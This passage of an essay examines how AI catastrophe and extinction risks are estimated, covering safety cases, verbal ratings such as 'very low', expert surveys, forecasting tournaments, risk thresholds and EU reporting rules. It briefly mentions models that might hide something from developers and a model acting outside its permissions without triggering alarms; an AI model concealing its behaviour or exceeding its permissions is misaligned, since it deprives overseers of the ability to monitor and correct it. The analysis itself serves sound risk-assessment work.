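Probabilities still have a use in this approach. Rushby gives the example of DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for some less critical ones. Skipping 45 objectives saves a lot of work, but it would help to know how much confidence engineers lose by doing so. According to Bloomfield's slides, such calculations are meant for exploring trade-offs, not for delivering a verdict. The evaluator gives the verdict in a signed statement that begins "On the basis of this case" and ends with her judgement that the system is, for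 example, adequately safe.

The approach suits AI less well than it suits aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence to rest on a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its developers have dealt with them. Developers do not understand large language models this well, so no amount of work can rule out some of the most serious defeaters, such as the possibility that a model is hiding something.

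In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and Krook tried Assurance 2.0 on an inability argument, the claim that a model can't give significant help to cybercriminals. They found it "challenging" to put numbers on their confidence, but working through the estimates helped them improve the case. To make the numbers easier to reproduce, they proposed a Delphi exercise in which language models play all the experts, giving estimates separately, reading one another's reasons and then revising. They used it only for the claims at the bottom of the argument, which the evidence supports directly.

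Anyone can easily repeat such an exercise and inspect the reasons, which is an improvement on one person's unexplained estimate of 90%. But repeating it would not show that the answer is right. In the cybercrime study by Murray and colleagues, estimates from a language model playing five experts implied a much smaller increase in losses than the human experts' estimates did. A developer also has to be careful about asking one AI how far to trust another, particularly if both come from the same family of models and might share a fault.

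### What "very low" means

In 1951, Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, found that a phrase his colleagues had agreed on hid wide disagreement about probability. His office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled, because he had taken the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

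METR's "low" and Anthropic's "very low" in 2025 present the same difficulty. METR may have thought the risk was ten times higher than Anthropic did, or the two may have had the same probability in mind. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the rating in the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" because the summary did not match the body of the document. The change apparently only corrected the text. But a reader could not have worked out from all the evidence in the system card which rating was the mistake.

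Some organisations define probability words with numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90%, "very unlikely" for at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%. These definitions are not fully effective if they appear only in a separate table. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers took the IPCC's words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the range next to the word helped.

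The IPCC's scale would be too coarse for AI catastrophes, since its lowest band includes both one in 100 and one in a billion. Aviation regulators require a failure that would destroy an aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about once per billion flight hours. A scale for AI could also distinguish small risks, using bands that each cover a factor of ten.

Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition in this setting. This matters more when a developer multiplies ratings, as Anthropic in effect does. If "low" means 20%, two low factors multiply to 4%, but if it means 1%, they multiply to 0.01%, which is 400 times smaller. A reader also can't use such ratings to add up the risk from several models. People might reasonably call a risk of either one in 1,000 or one in a million "very low". If the risks are independent, twenty models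 at one in 1,000 each would together carry a risk of about 2%, while twenty at one in a million each would carry about one in 50,000.

Developers can reply that giving a number would imply more knowledge than they have. In its section on automated research, Anthropic writes that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A single figure would hide any disagreement among its staff, but Anthropic could publish a range instead. If staff estimates ran from one in 10,000 to one in 50, it could report both ends and the main reasons for the difference.

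If a developer calls a risk "very low" without giving a range, readers can still check whether that verdict fits the ratings of its parts, as Mowshowitz did with Claim 8, and whether a later model has a higher rating than an earlier one. They can also check the factual claims beneath it, such as whether the filters were running. They can't check the size of the risk, and a range would not change that while no catastrophe has happened. Developers could, however, put probabilities on smaller events that their safety cases depend on, such as finding within six months that a safeguard had been off, or that a model had acted outside its permissions without setting off an alarm. Such events have already happened several times, so outsiders could soon start scoring the forecasts.

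## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Developers mostly state the conclusions of their safety cases in words, whereas participants in surveys and forecasting tournaments give numerical probabilities. Many of the best-known figures for the risk of extinction from AI come from these surveys and tournaments. The answers are credences, but the organisers choose whom to ask, how to word the question and what to reward. These choices can change the answers, in one case by a factor of several hundred thousand.

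### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey included 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something as bad. According to AI Impacts, the median answer was 5% or more across four questions.

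The results of the 2024 round came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports them. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

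AI Impacts also asked two other versions of the question. Across all three, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, 26% gave at least 25%, and the mean was 18.2%. A minority must have given very high figures, since the mean was so far above the median. If people who answered below 10% averaged 2%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 12%, the remaining 26% would have averaged about 55%.

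The median on the general question seems to have doubled in a year, from 5% in 2023, but this may overstate how much opinion changed. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next when only a few of them change their answers. If about twenty of the 1,489 respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median across the three versions would have fallen below 10%. On one of the 2023 questions, slightly more than half of respondents had already given at least 10%.

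Small differences in wording can change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing of the extinction question.

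Narayanan and Kapoor cite criticism that the survey suffers from non-response bias, which arises when people who reply differ from people who don't. With a response rate of 10%, this could change the result considerably. If 51% of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only 25% of the others would, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%. Korzekwa and the other organisers of the 2023 round looked for such a bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents are. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

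Someone can also give a 10% chance of catastrophe without thinking about it much. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. The 2024 respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of that summer, or the two surveys may have asked different people different questions.

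### The 2022 tournament

A survey records each person's first answer. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to see what would happen if people had months to argue, so it ran a tournament from June to October 2022, described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The participants, 169 in all according to Longterm Wiki, were experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. They tried to persuade one another, and the Institute offered money to those who succeeded.

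Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind up to 2024, quote these forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The AI experts differ even more among themselves, with a 75th percentile 48 times the 25th. Few people changed their minds during the tournament.

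The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. In theory, if everyone works hard at the question, their answers should move towards the truth, so the best way to predict them is to try to answer the question correctly. In some real settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring.

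Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers works only if effort brings them closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does for extinction, where there is little evidence to find. They add that the published medians now give forecasters an easier way to predict one another. In a new tournament, someone who expects the others to remember the published median of 3% could do well by answering 3%. The answers might then be closer together than in 2022, even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

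In the Institute's next study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, worked together to find the source of the disagreement. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant subjects, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

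People this far apart can accept the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose an event occurs that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, each side should multiply its odds of catastrophe by ten. The concerned side moves from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics move from 0.12% to 1.2%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them in percentage points has more than tripled. To reach the 20% where the concerned side started, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

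### The LEAP panel

The Institute now runs a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer.

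In the spring of 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that it asked separately about a catastrophe from any source and one that AI directly causes. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
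| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The 2022 tournament included a similar question. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 2.13%, close to the new figure, but their median for 2030 was 0.01%, a tenth of the new one. The experts' median for 2100 was 12%, more than twice the new one. The two exercises had different participants, so these comparisons don't show that any individual changed their mind.

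Expert polls that use a lower threshold for catastrophe can produce far higher probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carry on as usual. Their examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas the LEAP question requires about 800 million deaths. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85% if those 18 risks were independent, but it could be not much more than 10% if they all depended on the same few events. A newspaper could therefore cite a study to report either that experts expect an AI catastrophe by 2030 or that they put the chance at 0.3%.

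Organisers can also misread their own questions. The Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after an error about a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster can expect 20% of a panel to choose an answer and still be sure that the answer is wrong, so her 20% isn't the probability that the answer is right.

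LEAP also asked how rapid AI progress would change the risk. Both the more and the less worried forecasters roughly doubled their estimates, and both thought slower progress would be much safer. This agreement about what raises the risk is more informative than the medians, because the two groups reached it from very different initial estimates.

### Using nearer events to choose between forecasters

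Forecasts for the next few years can help readers decide whom to believe about 2100 if the two sides' forecasts differ. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to the concerned and sceptical participants in the Institute's study, so her own estimate for 2100 is about 10%. Suppose also that the concerned side gives a 60% chance that an AI will pass a certain test by 2028, and the sceptics give 20%. If an AI passes, she should give the concerned side three times as much weight as the sceptics, which raises her estimate to about 15%. If both sides had said 20%, the result would leave her estimate at about 10%.

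There is some evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites recent benchmark results that suggest the median expert expects substantially too little progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026.

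This makes superforecasters' record on other subjects a weaker reason to trust them about AI. But it doesn't show that the concerned side is right about extinction, since an AI can be more capable than people expected without being more dangerous. The LEAP answers suggest how much the forecasters should change their own estimates. If assuming rapid progress doubles a superforecaster's estimate, learning that progress is rapid should take her from 2.4% to about 5%. That is a large change, but most of her disagreement with someone at 20% must be about something else.

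### One in 50 or one in 30 million

The Institute also asked 912 college graduates about extinction. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers looked sensible because they were close to the experts' medians of 6% and 3%.

In a follow-up survey, the Institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller than before.

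The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes this mainly to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard or already has in mind. "One in X" brings to mind lotteries and lightning strikes, while percentages bring to mind everyday chances between 1 and 100. The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. At least one of the answers was wrong by several orders of magnitude, but the experiment doesn't show which was better. People whose answers change this much probably had no settled opinion beforehand and formed one from the format and examples they were given. The participants were members of the public, and experts who have thought about AI for years might give steadier answers. But most published expert estimates are also percentages,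 so the agreement between experts and the public in the first survey is weak evidence that either group was right.

Several of titotal's other reasons apply to experts as well. One is that estimates of extinction risk have no natural bounds. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits how wrong her guess can be. Common sense doesn't rule out a probability of extinction of 10%, one in a million or far less.

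Caution can also push an estimate up. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because it would seem arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

Data on smaller disasters give limited help in estimating the chance of extinction. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the number of deaths follows a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. By extending the line to the whole human population, titotal gets a three in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years, and advises readers not to take it seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the line has to continue for seven more. The exponent, which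 sets the slope of the line, also ranged from 1.5 to 3 over the years. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. For AI, there are far fewer deaths to count, and they would describe present systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

The last reason is groupthink. If a prominent thinker suggests 5%, others may settle near it out of deference, and 5% becomes the moderate position. Agreement among many people is impressive only if they reached their views separately. If 1,489 people made independent errors of similar size, averaging would shrink the typical error almost fortyfold, but it wouldn't shrink an error they all shared. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers were given the AI Impacts question.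 Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, which include the expert polls.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. The first is induction, which estimates the probability from how often similar things have happened, but extinction through AI has no suitable reference class. The second is deduction, which calculates the probability from a theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs as much as a brain and making further assumptions about the brain. Even if these assumptions are right, they don't show whether people would lose control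 of the AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining option, subjective probability, "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who offers one still needs an inductive or deductive basis for it and has only avoided explaining that basis. They read the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation that anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally kill everyone.

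Narayanan and Kapoor object to using estimates of AI risk in policy partly on moral grounds. A liberal state, they argue, shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think the numbers don't help officials communicate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

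The claim that the numbers have no inductive or deductive basis is largely correct for extinction. Forecasters in the tournaments disagreed widely and continued to disagree, as one would expect if they were reporting their worldviews. Carlsmith's estimate divided the judgement into steps, but each step still required judgement. The claim is less convincing for narrower questions on which experts have relevant knowledge. Longterm Wiki describes a study in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, considered how language models might affect epidemics. The median expert thought certain advances in AI would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. This estimate is still a judgement, but it draws on the specialists' knowledge of pathogens, and others can observe whether the advances occur.

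Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Interviews can have a similar selection problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One put the chance of extinction at about half, and another at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

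Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons fails, because the logarithmic score doesn't reward an uncertain forecaster for reporting the top of her range. They suggest she will do so to be safe, since the score penalises her without limit if she gives a probability of zero to something that then happens. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the answer with the best expected score is the mean, 3.37%. They acknowledge in a footnote that their complaint is really that the mean may be far above the median. But the mean is the right figure for her, as it was for someone unsure which of Froolow's worlds she lives in.

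Some biases push the estimates down instead. titotal mentions normalcy bias (the assumption that the future will resemble the present) and the wish to avoid frightening information. We have no way to add up these effects, so we can say that the estimates may be badly wrong, but not that they are too high.

### What scored forecasts add

Hickman works for Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute. Besides the argument from accountability, Hickman replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that a series of forecasts can inform people even about an event with no clear precedent. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. A reader would have learned more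 from these estimates than from the press, which over the same weeks published articles saying that Russia probably wouldn't invade, that an invasion was a "distinct possibility" and that it would not happen.

The example works well for wars, where troop movements are evidence and the answer comes within months. For extinction by 2100, it supports only scoring forecasts of events that might come first. Hickman makes a similar point and thinks most of the value for policymakers lies in identifying warning signs and agreeing in advance on what would count as one. These scored forecasts are meant to be used alongside scenario planning and other qualitative work.

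Hickman illustrates this with two people who disagree about AI. The first puts the existential risk at 10% and sees an 80% chance that AI will help cause a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. Because this person already expects the attack, it would raise their risk estimate only to 10.2%. The second puts the risk at one in a million and gives the attack only a 1% chance, so it would raise their estimate a thousandfold, to one in a thousand.

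However, the second person's numbers can't all be right. If there is a 1% chance of an attack, and the risk after an attack would be one in a thousand, that possibility alone contributes one in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times her overall estimate of one in a million. She has to raise that estimate, lower the chance of an attack, or raise her estimate of the risk by less if one happens. Hickman seems not to have noticed this, but it strengthens the argument for writing such numbers down. If she had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have found the inconsistency. Fixing it would make her views consistent, but not necessarily accurate.

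### Unreliable in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help over a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. But they also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Critics replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that a particular policy would raise it. The critics are right, because "likely to increase existential risk" is itself a claim about the probability of extinction, and it has no better reference class or theory behind it than the figures Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

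In a footnote, they defend the asymmetry by saying that only people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates. That is a reasonable principle about coercion, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

The computer scientist Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raised a related objection in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that they otherwise resemble religious arguments. Hubinger's figure is very hard to test. Suppose someone thinks the risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, her confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, and her confidence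 in the lower one should rise only to about 53%, because survival was likely under either.

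## What an informal estimate can support

Nobody can test a forecast like Hubinger's by waiting, but people still have to decide how to treat AI in the meantime. They need an accurate probability for some of these decisions, but for others they need only a rough one, or a number that two people use in the same way.

### Choosing a precaution

Suppose a disaster would cost *L* and a precaution costs *C*. The disaster has probability *p* without the precaution and *q* with it. Someone who skips the precaution faces an expected loss of *pL*, and someone who takes it faces *C* + *qL*. The precaution is worth taking if *C* + *qL* is less than *pL*, which rearranges to:

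p − q > C ÷ L

In words, the probability that the precaution removes must exceed its cost divided by the loss.

Suppose the precaution costs 1 and completely removes the risk of a loss of 1,000. The threshold is then 0.1%. A person who puts the risk somewhere between 0.4% and 20% should take the precaution, because even 0.4% is four times the threshold. Her range is very wide, but narrowing it wouldn't change her decision. If her range runs from 0.01% to 20%, she can't decide by this rule, because the threshold falls inside the range. At the low end the precaution costs ten times what it saves on average, and at the high end it saves 200 times what it costs.

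People who disagree about the risk can sometimes agree on a precaution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned participants put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Suppose both groups agree that a precaution would cost 0.1% of the loss it is meant to prevent. If it would eliminate the risk, both groups should accept it, because both estimates are above 0.1%. If it would only halve the risk, the sceptics should refuse it, because by their estimate it would lower the risk by just 0.06 percentage points.

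A precaution can also add risk. Suppose that delaying a model removes between 0 and 2 percentage points of risk, but adds between 0 and 1 because a less careful company takes the lead. The net effect could be anything from a one-point increase in risk to a two-point reduction, so the delay might not be worthwhile even if it cost nothing. An informal estimate therefore supports cheap measures with few side effects, such as backups or better monitoring, more strongly than it supports a long pause or a rush to build.

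The size of the loss is a judgement too. Someone who counts all future generations might put *L* at a billion, which lowers the threshold to one in a billion. Nearly any estimate of AI risk would then justify the precaution, even one based on no evidence.

### Ranges that contain the threshold

The person whose range runs from 0.01% to 20% faces these expected losses:

| | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 20% |
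|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 1 | 1 |
| Skip it | 0.1 | 200 |

She could adopt the rule of acting only if acting is better at every probability in her range. She would then skip the precaution, and accept an expected loss that might be 200 in order to save 1. But the rule favours whatever she is already doing. If the precaution were already in place, she would keep it, because removing it would not be better at every probability in her range.

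Alternatively, she could guard against the worst by choosing the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. She would then take the precaution, since 1 is less than 200. But this rule makes her decision depend entirely on the top of her range, which may be the figure with the least support. She would accept a loss of up to 200 to avoid a disaster whose expected loss might be 0.1, and anyone who persuaded her to raise the top of the range to 40% would double that limit. The rule is also little help if both options could end in disaster, for example because a delay might let a less careful company take the lead.

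She doesn't need a special rule if she is willing to make one more judgement and give the two ends equal weight. The average risk is then about 10%, the expected loss is about 100, and the precaution is clearly worthwhile.

She might also look for more evidence first. With equal weights, a study revealing the true figure would be worth up to 0.45 to her, because half the time it would stop her from spending 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. If her whole range were above the threshold, the same study would be worth nothing for this decision, however uncertain she was.

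### Disagreements, rankings and changes of mind

Two people can use informal estimates to find where they disagree, as long as they define their terms the same way. Carlsmith and Nate Soares found their main disagreement by comparing numbers that neither of them could derive.

Ranking risks requires more, because the estimates have to be in the right order. Suppose someone puts one risk at 5% and another at 2%, and each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the errors are unrelated, the first risk has only about a 61% chance of being larger. (This treats a factor of ten as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.) If the estimates were 5% and 0.05%, the chance would be about 92%. Exaggerating all risks by the same factor would not affect the order, so a ranking can be right even if every number in it is too high.

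Numbers can record changes of mind that words are too coarse to show. If "likely" covers everything from 65% to 95%, a forecaster can revise her estimate considerably and still use the same word. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether the finer detail in people's numbers contains any information. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament to match common verbal expressions, including some that intelligence analysts are told to use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

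Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives some events a 70% chance and others 90%. If an editor rounds both to "likely" and readers take this to mean 80%, the average Brier score gets worse by 0.01, the square of the 0.1 change in each forecast. If both groups of events had instead happened 80% of the time, the forecaster's distinction between them would have been arbitrary, and rounding would have improved the score.

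Friedman and colleagues conclude that explicit probabilities can be justified even in a field as complex as world politics. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that hardly anyone had rigorously tested the common objection that precise numbers might bias analysts or the people they advise.

It is less clear whether the finding about rounding applies to extinction. Extinction can happen only once, but that alone is no reason to reject the comparison, because *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how to improve forecasts of unique geopolitical events.

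A better reason is that the tournament's questions were eventually answered, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes and researchers could measure who was right. Nobody gets such feedback about extinction by 2100, so we can't tell whether a forecaster who says 3% instead of 4% knows something or just prefers the number.

The probabilities may also be too small for the usual rounding test. Rounding either 0.01% or 2% to 1% changes the expected Brier score by only about 0.0001. But someone who takes a precaution whenever the risk exceeds 0.1% would take it unnecessarily if 0.01% were rounded to 1%. A commenter on the forum post *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* points out that the result of a rounding test depends on the scoring rule. The finding is therefore good evidence for giving numbers on questions about AI that resolve within a few years, but weak evidence for giving precise numbers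 about extinction.

A series of numerical estimates can still reveal a fault when the question never resolves. A coherent forecaster can't expect her own estimate to rise, because if she expected to say 15% next year, she should say 15% now. Her changes should therefore be unpredictable. It follows that their squares should add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her first estimate. (This is the variance of the outcome when we code it as 0 or 1.)

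For a first estimate of 10%, the limit is 0.09. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 25% and back twice reaches it, because each 15-point change adds 0.0225. If her estimate keeps moving this much, she is probably reacting to something besides evidence. Carlsmith noticed that his own estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. This would have been hard to notice if he had only ever written "a serious risk".

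### Certifying a system

A regulator who certifies a system has to know that the probability of harm is below a fixed limit, so the absolute size of the number matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects such limits from other industries. The limit in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators have to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

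These limits reflect values as well as engineering. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The limits also depend on what they cover. The US space industry replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total.

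Engineers can't confirm all of these numbers by testing, so aviation relies on development standards such as DO-178C for software. But aircraft and reactors have long operating records and parts that behave in known ways, which gives regulators evidence to compare with the target.

Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable". They recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use it to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. For example, a company might allow a model to raise the chance of a biological attack by at most 0.01%. It would then work out how an attack could happen and how capable an AI would have to be to exceed the limit, and test its models for that level of ability. A model that reached that level would need stronger safeguards.

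Setting a risk limit in advance moves most of the guesswork from the release decision to an earlier stage, when the company has less reason to favour one answer. The company also can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

But the limit gives the company an incentive to produce low estimates. If its evidence is compatible with anything from 0.01% to 20% and the limit is 0.1%, it can report 0.05% and pass without contradicting the evidence. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one step of an attack without estimating the total. They also warn about the choice of baseline, because if every company counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors are already doing, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. For these reasons, they want limits on AI risk to inform decisions but not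 determine them until the estimates improve.

### What European developers have to submit

The European Union's rules are close to this recommendation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to deal with risks of large-scale harm, and they can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask developers to estimate the probability and severity of each such risk. The estimates can be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. A developer may give a score such as "moderate", an entry such as "probability: unlikely" beside "impact: high", or a range of percentages beside a range of damage in euros. Verbal ratings like Anthropic's are therefore an acceptable format.

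The developer also decides what counts as acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what its models can do, and add a safety margin for errors in its assessment. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and must give the regulator a detailed justification. Two developers could therefore both report a "moderate" risk and reach opposite decisions. The Oxford AI governance group AIGI (2025) argues that defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. A percentage would do this better than "moderate", because a regulator could compare it between companies.

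Outsiders could score one of the estimates the Code requires if developers published it. Each developer has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and it may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Outsiders may be able to compare the estimate with the actual date within a few years.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code (Joana Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now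 inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies and concerned their training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

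By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these requests and an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, using evaluations, removal from the market and fines as well as requests for information. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Incident counts are a sensible place to start because the Commission can check them without anyone calculating the probability of a catastrophe.

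### Whether to state a number at all

One argument for always stating a number is that every decision implies one. Someone who refuses to pay $1 for complete protection against a $1,000 loss is acting as if the risk is below 0.1%, so she might as well write that down. *The Bayesian Mindset*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, discusses the theorems behind this argument and explains that people whose choices don't fit any set of probabilities and values are choosing inconsistently, or at least oddly. But the theorems require only that people act as if they had probabilities, not that they write them down.

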